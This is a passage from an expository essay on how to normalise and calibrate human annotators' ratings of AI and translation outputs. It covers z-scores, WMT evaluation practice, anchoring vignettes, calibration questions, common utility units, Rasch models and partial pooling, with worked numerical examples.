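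With z-scores, unlike range normalisation, adding a copy of an option can change the result. If we add a fifth option identical to A to the original example, so that person 1 rates it 100 and person 2 rates it 0, the standard deviations become 48.2 and 49.0. A now totals 2.07 and B 2.14, so B wins, although neither person has changed their mind. A developer who entered two nearly identical versions of A in a test could make A lose. The copy is a redundant option, so this breaks Dhillon and Mertens's axiom. Splitting A's weight between the two copies when calculating the standard deviations would avoid the problem, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give every option.

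### Dependence on the set of options

Range normalisation is unaffected by copies but sensitive to extremes. Suppose two people have these utilities:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Both scales already run from 0 to 1, and X wins by 1.2 to 1. Adding an option W, worth −9 to person 1 and 0 to person 2, widens the range of person 1's utilities to 10 points. After normalisation, X is still worth 1 to person 1, but Y and Z rise to 0.9 and W is worth 0. Person 2's scores don't change, and Y now wins by 1.9 to 1.2.

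Both people prefer X to W, so nobody would choose W. But including W makes the difference between X and Y small on person 1's scale, which removes most of person 1's influence over the choice. Z-scores produce the same reversal.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that Kenneth Arrow had noticed the problem by 1951. The paper proposes an index that sets each person's scale using only undominated options, those for which no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. W would then have no effect. But in this example only X and Y are undominated, so each person would give 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and adding the scores would produce a tie.

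Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of relative utilitarianism, one that normalises over the available options and one that normalises over a much wider set. They defend the first by arguing that which options are available can matter to fairness. In an example from Sen, a polite guest may refuse the last apple in a basket but take the same apple when there is another. The first version also needs no information about options outside the current choice.

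But normalising over only the outputs on offer can also produce cycles. With only two outputs, each annotator's normalised scores amount to a vote, so the three annotators whose majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would produce the same cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method they consider has this problem. They also object that narrow methods cannot allow a decision to matter more to one person than to another. They prefer the wide set but concede that it is harder to use, because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all the options a person might ever face.

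A wide set of options can restore some of the information about intensity that normalisation removes. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce. Under plan x, four of five children would get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth would die of a disease that plan y would cure. If the scale covers only these two plans, x wins by four to one. If it also includes plans under which each of the other children would die, the extra toy takes up only a tiny part of each child's range, and y wins.

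The same method works for the five annotators who had to choose between two answer formats. Three slightly preferred X, and the two who used screen readers found X's tables garbled. Suppose they also rate an answer that nobody can read:

| | X | Y | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, each | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Two screen-reader users, each | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When only X and Y are compared, X wins by 3 to 2. When the unreadable answer is included, the three annotators give X a score of 1 and Y 0.91, while the two screen-reader users give X 0 and Y 1, so Y wins by 4.7 to 3. Y's win is the better result only if an unreadable answer is about equally bad for everyone. Normalisation was supposed to make that kind of assumption about comparing people unnecessary.

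### Easy items, few ratings and flat raters

Normalisation treats differences in the mean and spread of annotators' ratings as differences in how they use the scale, but these differences can also come from what the annotators rated. Suppose two annotators use the scale identically, but one sees good outputs and rates them 80 and 90, while the other sees bad ones and rates them 20 and 30. After z-scoring, the output rated 30 and the output rated 90 both score 1.

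From 2017, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine-translation conference and contest, asked annotators to score translations from 0 to 100 and ranked the systems by average z-score. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, explains that z-scores work well when annotators score the same translations. If they score different ones, an annotator's higher average may reflect leniency or better translations, and the annotator with the higher average could even be the stricter one.

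Knowles uses batches of four translations to show how much a translation's z-score can depend on the others in its batch. The z-scores use the sample standard deviation, which divides by m − 1 instead of m. A raw score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0 in a batch with raw scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75. It becomes 0.39 in a batch with scores of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in one with scores of 25, 50, 75 and 100, so a translation benefits from appearing alongside bad ones.

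Changes to WMT's procedures made this more likely. In 2018 the standard batches contained the same share of translations from every system, which averaged out such effects. In 2019 the organisers began showing annotators whole documents and filled batches by drawing documents at random from all systems, so the mix could differ between batches. In 2020 some batches included deliberately damaged translations to check annotators' attention. The organisers left these out of the systems' averages but used them to calculate each mean and standard deviation, so the damaged translations could affect the scores in the same way as option W. On one platform that year, the share of batches containing a human translation ranged from 8% to 73% across language pairs.

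That platform also gave each batch its own identification number, so the z-scores used the mean and standard deviation of a single batch rather than of everything the person had rated. Small samples make both statistics unreliable. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from five ratings is typically off by about a third, and one from 50 by about a tenth. Partial pooling, which mixes an annotator's own data with the population average, reduces this error.

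Annotators who give almost everything the same rating cause a related problem. Someone who rates nine outputs 70 and a tenth 71 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the tenth output gets a z-score of 3, the highest possible in a set of ten. Yet the one-point difference may be a slip of the hand on the slider. If all ten ratings are equal, the formula divides by zero, and WMT removed such annotators. Removing them does not change the order of the systems if everyone rates everything, but it can when annotators rate different outputs.

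A narrow spread can also reflect an annotator's real opinion. An annotator may rate every output between 68 and 72 because the outputs all seem about equally good. Normalisation then gives these slight preferences as much weight as the strong preferences of someone who used the whole slider for the same outputs. This is acceptable if the goal is to give annotators equal say. If the average is meant to estimate how much each output benefits people, though, it is an error unless narrow spreads mostly reflect how annotators habitually use the slider.

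### Whether normalisation changes system rankings

Riley and colleagues tested normalisation in their simulated translation studies. They used 181 documents translated by 15 systems into German and by 13 into Chinese. Three translators had assessed every version of a document, so the simulations could draw on different translators' scores each time. They counted a ranking as stable only if a repeat study reversed none of the first study's statistically significant differences.

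The comparison covered raw scores and three kinds of normalisation. The first multiplied each translator's scores by a constant so that all translators had the same mean. The second did the same, then gave more weight to translators who found more errors, on the theory that experts miss real errors more often than they invent false ones. The third used z-scores. Multiplying makes sense for these data because the scores are error penalties that start from zero, so a harsh translator produces larger numbers and has more influence on the average.

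Z-scores gave the most stable rankings under the recommended design, in which one translator scores all systems' versions of a document and every translator does an equal share of the work. The gain was modest for Chinese. For German, it was larger in small studies but quite small in studies with many documents.

Normalisation helped more when the study design was worse. When the simulation did not keep the versions of a document together, z-scores made results considerably more stable, and equalising the means did almost as well. This suggests that most of the error normalisation could correct came from differences in average harshness. For Chinese, normalisation could fully make up for the poor design. Z-scores also helped when a few translators did most of the work, although for German these studies were still less stable than studies with balanced workloads and raw scores. Weighting translators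 by the number of errors they found helped little when the versions of a document were split up.

Under the recommended design, assigning documents to translators well mattered more than normalisation. Keeping all versions of a document with one translator roughly doubled stability for German compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly, since z-scores help most when researchers ignore the other recommendations. They also note that a stable ranking could still be wrong. If normalisation removed a real difference in every study, the rankings would agree but share the same error.

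Knowles found errors of this kind in simulations based on WMT data from 2018 to 2020. Including unusually good or bad systems could change both the order of the other systems and which of them counted as significantly different. If z-scores corrected only for differences between annotators, removing one system would not change the order of the others.

Normalisation has less to correct when annotators are similarly strict. For *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) collected 15,000 annotations from 148 crowdworkers. The workers rated real photographs and images that four models had generated from 1,000 captions, using five-point scales for how real each image looked and how well it matched its caption.

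Some workers' average ratings were far above or below the rest. When Otani and colleagues adjusted each rating for the average rating of the same image, many of these averages moved towards the middle, which suggests that some workers had received unusually good or bad images. A few outliers remained, mostly in the caption ratings. The researchers concluded that annotator bias in the dataset was "not severe".

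Their evidence is weaker than that verdict suggests. They cite agreement of 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for captions on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but those values leave room for plenty of disagreement. Each image's average came from only three ratings, including the worker's own, so the adjustment hid about a third of any leniency. They also looked at average ratings but not at how widely each worker's ratings were spread. Still, the models' average realism scores were 3.09, 2.56, 2.19 and 1.77, far enough apart that mild differences in leniency would probably not have changed the order.

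In an earlier pilot from the same study, more specific questions and labels raised agreement from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for captions. Some of what looks like an annotator's personal habit may therefore be a response to vague labels. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* also found that small features of the interface could influence how WMT annotators used the scale.

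Recent machine-translation evaluations have moved away from z-scores. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100. The paper calculates each system's score as the plain average of these scores. WMT used this method for most languages in 2025 and also ranked systems by plain averages.

The newest version of the method is meant to get annotators to use the scale in a similar way from the start. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides the scale into 5-point steps and describes what each part of it means. A score of 45 to 60, for example, means that a translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Annotators can also see several translations of the same text side by side.

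In a small test on English-to-Japanese translation, the new scale and instructions reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Ranking stability hardly changed, going from 0.964 to 0.962. In a larger test with nine systems and a human translator, showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the average difference from 20.0 to 17.0 points and the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. Stability rose slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813.

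Zouhar and colleagues did not compare these rankings with z-scored ones, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from normalisation. Differences of 17 points between annotators are still large next to the gaps between the best systems, which were often under 3 points. The top two and bottom two systems stayed the same however many translations annotators saw at once, but the human translator rose from fifth place to third when annotators saw three instead of one. The average raw score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also rose, from 80.4 when annotators saw one translation at a time to 85.4 when they saw two, so averages from different layouts are not directly comparable, even with a carefully labelled scale.

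## The case for calibrating against shared reference items

Normalisation can't distinguish an annotator who uses a narrow part of the slider out of habit from one who thinks the outputs are about equally good. Calibration is meant to separate the two by adding reference items, which everybody rates and which have the same true value for everybody. If two annotators rate a reference item differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale, apart from random error. Researchers can then use that difference to correct the annotators' other ratings.

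### Recovering an annotator's scale from two items

Suppose again that each rating equals an offset plus a stretch times the underlying judgement. Two reference answers, one bad and one good, are enough to find both numbers. If we set the bad answer's true value at 0 and the good one's at 1, an annotator's rating of the bad answer is their offset, and the gap between their two ratings is their stretch. Any other rating then converts to the common scale as follows:

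judgement = (rating − rating of bad reference) / (rating of good reference − rating of bad reference)

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use the same formula to explain their method for surveys. It can settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben if they also rate the two reference answers:

| | Bad reference | Good reference | X | Y | X, converted | Y, converted |
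|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben | 48 | 58 | 50 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

X has the higher raw average, 70 to 50, but Y has the higher average after conversion, 0.79 to 0.60. Ana's scores for the reference answers are 80 points apart and Ben's are 10 points apart, so one of Ben's points is worth eight of Ana's. Y comes out ahead whenever one of Ben's points is worth more than five of Ana's.

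With two reference items, a small error in one rating can change the result. If Ben had rated the good reference 65 instead of 58, his stretch would have been 17, each of his points would have been worth 4.7 of Ana's, and X would have won. Using more reference items makes such errors more likely to average out.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers developed the method because people's descriptions of their own lives can be badly misleading. In an example King and colleagues quote from Amartya Sen, Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its people also report the most illness. Bihar has poor medical care and low longevity, yet its people report some of the least illness.

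King and colleagues' reference items are anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people. Respondents rate themselves and then the people in the vignettes on the same scale. To study how much say people feel they have in government, the researchers described five people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses, at the other extreme, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Respondents chose from five answers ranging from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

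The simplest correction records where respondents place themselves among the vignettes. With two vignettes there are five positions: below the lower one, level with it, between the two, level with the higher one, and above it. J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions. This method uses only the order of each person's answers, so the steps on the scale need not be even. However, it loses information when people give two vignettes the same rating or rank them in an unexpected order.

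King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexican voters had recently voted out their long-ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government. The correction reversed the result, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, sex and education, the correction turned a Chinese lead of 0.67 standard deviations into a deficit of 0.36.

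Nobody can measure political say directly, but eyesight can be measured, so a comparison of eyesight in Slovakia and China is a better test. Surveys for the World Health Organization asked 1,183 people in Slovakia and 9,484 in China how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road. A random half also took the Snellen test, in which people read rows of shrinking letters on a chart. The average Chinese respondent could see at 6 metres what someone with normal sight can see from 10.8 metres. The figure for Slovaks was 8.0 metres, which means their eyesight was considerably better.

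The respondents' own ratings showed no significant difference between China and Slovakia. After correction with eight vignettes, Chinese respondents' eyesight was 0.46 standard deviations worse than Slovaks', in line with the eye-chart test. Slovaks had apparently judged their own sight by a higher standard. The eye-chart test and the survey model use different units, so the comparison confirms the direction of the correction but not its size.

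### What the correction assumes

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for example, respondents who feel inferior demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think Alison's influence comes from elections while others think it comes from personal connections.

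The correction can still help if response consistency holds only roughly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, points out that the remaining error is the bias in a person's self-rating minus the bias in their vignette ratings. Someone who is 15 points too generous to themselves and 10 points too generous to the people in the vignettes ends up only 5 points too high. But someone who is 5 points too generous to themselves and 15 points too generous to the people in the vignettes ends up 10 points too low, a larger error than the original 5. According to the guide, the correction should help in most cases because the same person, with the same habits, gives both ratings.

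One check on vignette equivalence is whether respondents rank the vignettes in the intended order. In the China–Mexico study, the model's estimates put all five in that order. This check can reveal a vignette that people misread, but not a group that reads every vignette more favourably than other groups do.

In their study of wellbeing ratings, Benjamin and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from the economist Angus Deaton, that a vignette leaves out most of a person's life and respondents may fill the gaps with details from their own. They may also struggle to imagine circumstances very different from theirs. Deaton noted that response consistency can be tested, because it implies that people should rate themselves the same as a vignette that matches their own situation.

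Some of Benjamin and colleagues' results suggest that the worry is justified. Respondents' average ratings of vignettes had a correlation of 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives. For questions about pictures, which have nothing to do with wellbeing, the correlation was only 0.12. This may be because people use scales more consistently within one subject, but they may also project their own lives onto the vignettes. In the main survey, the researchers told respondents to imagine their own lives with certain details changed. The correlations hardly changed in a follow-up survey about other people's lives without that instruction, so people may fill in missing details from their own lives even when nobody tells them to.

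*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) tested for differences in scale use among Qatari citizens, which should be small because they are culturally very similar. It used three nationally representative surveys that asked about economic wellbeing and political say. Scale use still varied with age, sex, education and social class, by enough to produce misleading conclusions in uncorrected data. Annotators from a single country could therefore have the same problem. But the Qatari results are evidence about scale use only if vignette equivalence holds. If richer and poorer people picture different circumstances when they read the same description, their ratings will differ even if they use the scale identically.

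### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues relied less on vignettes by using a broader set of reference items, which they call calibration questions. Their main survey had 18 of these questions. Nine were visual and asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on the map of a fictional continent. The other nine were vignettes on fairly concrete matters, such as how well someone remembers things.

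The researchers took the average respondent's use of the slider as the common scale. For each respondent, they plotted the person's 18 ratings against everyone's average ratings and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the person's stretch, which they call the "stretcher". They call the person's offset the "shifter" and measured it near 60 on the slider because it is unrelated to the stretcher there.

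The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points. An estimated 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so where the average respondent reports a difference of 10 points, one person might report 4 and another 16. Demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so correcting for an annotator's age or education would leave most of these differences in place.

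Stretch was also more stable than offset. When 2,472 respondents answered the same questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variance in stretch persisted, but only 55% of the variance in offset. If annotators behave the same way, a measurement of someone's stretch may stay useful for weeks, while their offset needs to be checked more often.

Even 18 questions were too few to correct individuals reliably. The random part of a single answer had a standard deviation of about 16 points, more than twice the error that would have changed the outcome for Ana and Ben. The typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, compared with a spread of 0.38 in the estimates. Converting a rating means dividing by the stretcher, so an estimate close to zero can produce an absurdly large result.

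Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected statistics for the whole group, such as averages, instead of individual ratings. Their algebra also shows when a raw average is wrong. Suppose all annotators rate both X and Y, and we scale their stretches to average 1. The offsets cancel, and

average raw gap between X and Y = average gap on the common scale + covariance of stretch and gap

The covariance is zero if people who prefer X have the same average stretch as people who prefer Y and if the strength of their preferences is unrelated to stretch. Pivato needed much the same condition for errors to cancel in large groups. Calibration lets researchers estimate the covariance instead of assuming it is zero.

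The correction barely changed the estimated relationships between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and marriage, but it changed several of those for anxiety. The average answer about life satisfaction was near 70, where different groups used the slider similarly, while the average for freedom from anxiety was near 55, where their use of it differed. A correction that works for good outputs may therefore be wrong for mediocre ones if the reference items cover only one part of the scale.

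Estimates of inequality changed most. On all four main wellbeing questions, the variance between people fell by more than half, but about four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error and only one fifth from correcting scale use.

To test the method, the researchers asked people to rate their height on the slider and to give it in feet and inches. A perfect match would give a coefficient of 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. Part of the improvement comes from removing random error, because the corrected figures are divided by a standard deviation that excludes it. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the correction for shifters and stretchers alone.

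Choosing calibration questions also involves a trade-off. People are more likely to agree about a circle than about a vignette, but they may not rate circles the way they rate their lives. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects, rating habits that applied to every subject accounted for only about three fifths of the differences in scale use. Calibrating annotators with circles alone would miss any habits specific to judging AI outputs.

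The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) contains two very favourable expert reviews of the study. Alberto Prati doubted that the correction would work as well with the two or three questions that most surveys have room for. Caspar Kaiser, who also co-wrote the study of uneven spacing on wellbeing scales, wanted comparisons with older correction methods and data from beyond American online workers. He thought the most important finding was the correction's small effect on the life-satisfaction results, since it suggests that scale use may distort such research less than people feared. Benjamin and colleagues were then preparing a revised version with data from a large representative sample, the Understanding America Study, and said they would examine how few questions are enough.

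### Reference points for AI outputs

A developer could calibrate annotators of AI outputs by inserting answers of known quality among the others, such as a correct answer and a version of it with three planted errors. This should work well for narrow qualities like accuracy or completeness. It is riskier for overall preference, because annotators may really disagree about the reference answers. Suppose the good reference answer is long and detailed, and Ben gives it 58 because he prefers short answers. The formula would treat his 58 as equivalent to Ana's 90 and multiply all his preferences by eight relative to hers, even though he might use the slider exactly as she does.

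Another approach is to anchor the scale in words. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked eight crowdworkers to judge whether answers to questions about news articles were complete. The workers chose one of four labels, from "complete" to "missing all", and explained their choice. The language model GPT-4 then used a written rubric to convert each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. For example, the rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer.

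The rubric is separate from the workers' task, so researchers can write it after collecting the judgements. Two workers who choose different labels for the same omission can also get similar scores if their explanations mention the omission.

Three experts applied the same rubric by hand to 145 of the judgements. On average, GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean score by 8.1 points, about as much as the experts differed from one another. Without the rubric, the average gap was 12.9 points. A simple rule that gave the four labels fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 had an average gap of 10.1 points.

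Most of the improvement over that rule came from spacing the labels better. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each of GPT-4's scores with the average score for its label, the gap from the experts' scores was 8.4 points, so the details of individual explanations reduced the gap by only 0.3 points. Those details helped to distinguish answers that lacked minor information, but for answers that lacked major information, the fixed rule was closer to the experts, with a gap of 12.8 points compared with 14.4 for GPT-4's scores.

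Rescaling did not make the workers agree more either. The average rank correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues were not trying to remove real disagreement, and the finer scale did not reduce agreement. But the result provides no evidence that differences in how workers used the labels were a major cause of disagreement.

Newer work, such as the Contrastive ESA study of 2026, gives annotators descriptions of the rating scale before they rate anything. These descriptions encourage annotators to use the scale in the same way but, unlike reference items, do not measure the differences that remain.

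Whoever writes a rubric also decides how much each fault counts. If an answer loses 40 points for missing a major point and 10 for missing a minor one, one major omission counts as much as four minor ones, whatever the annotators think. That may be reasonable when the developer has already defined what a good answer is. It is a problem when the purpose is to learn how much different faults matter to people, because the scores partly reflect weights that were chosen in advance.

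### A common unit for utility

Reference items work best when what people judge, such as the darkness of a circle, is the same for everybody. Luce and Raiffa doubted that utility has any such outside object. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose measuring against a change in outcomes instead of a single object.

Their simplest example is a good that everybody values at a constant rate, whatever else they have. Adding t units of it raises each person's utility by t, so it can serve as a common unit. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea to changes that involve no physical good. Write φₜ(x) for the outcome we get by adding t units of some change to outcome x. Adding zero units must leave x as it was, and adding s units and then t must have the same effect as adding s + t at once. The change is a unit for a person's utility function u if

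u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every amount t that it is possible to add. People's utilities are comparable if one such change is a unit for all of them.

Choosing the unit fixes each person's stretch but not their offset, which is all that unit comparability requires. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses only this information must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities, provided that the planner also respects unanimous preferences, treats everyone alike and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's impossibility result doesn't apply because people's utilities share a unit.

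A common unit requires a change that everyone regards as an improvement, so no such unit exists if, at some outcome, no change would please everybody. Similarly, calibration with reference answers fails if one annotator prefers the answer that the researchers consider bad.

More often, the difficulty is that several units are possible. Suppose Ana and Ben will both receive the same cash prize of $0, $50 or $100. On scales that run from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100, Ana values $50 at 0.9 and Ben values it at 0.2. They can each have $50 for certain, or toss one coin that gives both of them either $100 or nothing. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so Ana prefers the certain $50 and Ben prefers the toss. The table shows the sum of their utilities in three different units.

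| Change that counts as the same gain for both | Resulting method | $50 for certain | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing $0 with $100 | Relative utilitarianism | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Replacing $0 with $50 | A weighted sum of expected utilities | 2.00 | 3.06 |
| Multiplying the chance of every prize above $0 by the same factor | Nash welfare | −1.71 | −1.39 |

The certain $50 wins in the first row, and the coin toss wins in the other two. In the second row, we divide Ana's utilities by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.2, so that going from nothing to $50 is worth 1 to each of them. This gives Ben's preferences much more weight. In the third row, each person's utility is the logarithm of their original value, and adding logarithms ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the values. That is the Nash welfare rule, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome. (Strictly, the theory covers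 only lotteries in which every prize has some chance, but adding tiny chances of the missing prizes would not change the winners.)

Economists had justified these methods with separate sets of axioms. Caradonna and Raines show that all of them add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. They also prove that if people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, the only possible units are shifts of probability like those in the first two rows, proportional changes like the one in the third, and combinations of the two. This rules out most ways of rescaling people's utilities, but which option comes out best can still depend on which of the remaining ways is used.

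Using money does not guarantee a valid common unit. In one example, two tax reforms raise the same revenue from three households. One way to add up the effects in dollars is to calculate how much money each household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. This method favours one reform, while a valid common unit favours the other. No common unit fits the dollar figures, even though they all use the same prices. Asking annotators how much they would pay for a better answer could have the same problem.

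Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat several people's utilities as amounts of the same thing. They do not claim that these utilities measure what people actually feel, and they accept that choosing among valid units takes further economic or ethical arguments. Robbins could therefore repeat his objection, since counting the step from $0 to $100 as one unit for both Ana and Ben does not show that it matters equally to them. Similarly, when annotators judge how much they value an output, setting the step from the bad reference answer to the good one equal to 1 for everybody is a choice of unit. A different pair of reference answers could produce a different exchange rate between Ana's points and Ben's.

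## The case for estimating each annotator's scale

Reference items take up annotators' time, and two or three of them give only a rough idea of how someone uses a slider. But ordinary ratings also carry information about an annotator's scale. If Ben rates 50 outputs and his ratings tend to rise by one point whenever other people's rise by eight, he probably uses a narrow part of the slider. Defenders of this approach estimate each annotator's scale and the quality of the outputs together by fitting a statistical model to all the ratings.

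### A line for each annotator

The simplest model gives each annotator a straight line:

rating = stretch × item score + offset + noise

Each item has one score for all annotators, but each annotator has their own stretch and offset. The noise covers everything else, including slips, moods and tastes that other annotators don't share. Calibration with reference items uses the same rule, but researchers set those items' scores in advance, whereas here the computer must estimate the item scores too. It can start with each item's average rating, fit a line for each annotator, use the lines to convert the ratings to a common scale, recalculate the item scores, and repeat until the estimates barely change. The researchers must also choose a zero and a unit for the scale, for example by making the offsets average 0 and the stretches average 1.

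A shortened version of this works for ratings of speech quality. *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022) compared each listener's ratings on a five-point scale with the average that other listeners gave the same recordings. One correction took the listener's average difference from the others and subtracted it from the listener's ratings, and another fitted a line. Both brought the ratings of most of the 3,363 listeners closer to the average of listeners whose ratings were not used in the correction.

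Akrami and Gamper also applied the corrections to the test data for a neural network that predicts average ratings. The network's error was 0.59 points with uncorrected ratings, 0.53 after the offset correction and 0.39 after the line correction. However, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.80 with the corrected ratings for both corrections. The line correction may have reduced the error mainly by pulling noisy ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they are easier to predict. The researchers call these results preliminary.

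The model suits tasks in which all annotators are trying to measure the same thing. It suits preferences less well, because people who want different things don't share a single score for each item. If Ben likes short answers and most other annotators like long ones, their ratings do little to predict his, so his fitted line is nearly flat. The model then treats most of his opinions as noise and gives them little weight in the item scores. The model also cannot separate a large stretch due to habit from one due to strong feelings.

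Ignoring annotators' offsets can make chance patterns look real. *Who and What?* (2026) repeats an analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of text annotations, in which non-binary annotators' ratings were 0.23 points lower than men's. The difference was highly significant when the analysis ignored who had given each rating. Adding an offset for each annotator left the estimate at 0.23 but raised its standard error from 0.06 to 0.21, so the difference was no longer significant. If an analysis counts every rating as independent evidence, a few strict people who each rate many items can make their whole group look strict.

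Comparisons have no offset to estimate, but some models include a precision parameter for each annotator instead. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Examination boards have long had to deal with strict and lenient markers. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts the chance of each grade instead of the grade itself. For two neighbouring grades, k − 1 and k,

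log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Quality describes the output, difficulty describes the criterion (coherence may be harder to score well on than fluency), severity describes the rater, and the threshold applies to the step between the two grades. If the right-hand side equals 1 for a given summary and rater, that rater is 2.7 times as likely to choose "good" as "fair". A rater whose severity is 1 higher is equally likely to choose either grade for the same summary.

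Severity is an offset with its sign reversed. Unlike a straight line, the thresholds allow uneven steps between grades. The basic model has no stretch, but *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives each rater separate thresholds. A rater who stays near the middle of the scale has widely spread thresholds, because only an exceptionally good or bad output earns an extreme grade from that rater.

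They applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The raters had scored news summaries on four criteria, using a scale of 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. By raw average, the best language model was T5, and the best of the models trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries.

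The new order may not be right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate one model for all the sources, so they fitted a separate model to each, and separately fitted models do not automatically share a zero point. They also had no outside measure of quality to check the two rankings against.

Rasch models can also show when a scale does not work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. The language models still agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Annotators can therefore agree closely even when the steps of a scale do not mean what their labels suggest.

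### Why annotators must share items

Estimating each annotator's scale requires some overlap in what people rate. Suppose one group of annotators rates outputs A and B at 50 and 60, and another group rates C and D at 70 and 80. If everyone has a stretch of 1, each row of the table explains these ratings perfectly:

| First group's offset | Second group's offset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
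| 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 |

C and D may be better than A and B, equally good, or worse, and a thousand more annotators in each group would not settle which. Adding any amount to the second group's offset and subtracting it from the scores of C and D leaves every predicted rating unchanged, and so does doubling the group's stretch and halving those scores.

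One person who rates outputs from both sets can connect them. If someone in the first group also rates C and D and gives them 50 and 60, the second row is correct, apart from random error. Researchers can also connect the sets through outputs that both groups rate. They can estimate the difference in offset from one shared output, and the difference in stretch as well from two of different quality. Without any overlap, they need an outside assumption. For example, if they assigned annotators to the two groups at random, they can assume that both groups are equally lenient on average.

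Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output but warn that repeated ratings aren't enough if nobody outside a group of raters scores the same outputs as that group. Many of the OpenAI summaries had only one rater. The raters were connected because most of them scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, and some summaries had more than one rater.

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated one scale from the language models' answers and another from those of thousands of people. They aligned the two by assuming that the question about a comment's sentiment was equally difficult on both. On the aligned scales, the language models needed much stronger evidence than people did before they reported dehumanisation, violence or genocide. This result depends partly on using sentiment as the link, but the differences between questions on the same scale don't depend on that choice.

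### Partial pooling

Even with enough overlap, a line fitted to a handful of ratings can be badly wrong. Partial pooling moves each annotator's estimate towards the population average, and moves it further when the annotator's own data are less reliable:

estimate = ω × own value + (1 − ω) × population average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across annotators, and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's own value, which is how much it would vary if the same person rated different sets of items. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, then ω is 0.25. With an annotator's own stretch of 9 and a population average of 5, the estimate is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.

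V falls as the annotator rates more items. With four times as many similar items, V would be 3, ω would be 0.57, and the estimate would be 7.3. The adjustment helps on average because an unusually high estimate from a few ratings is usually high partly by chance.

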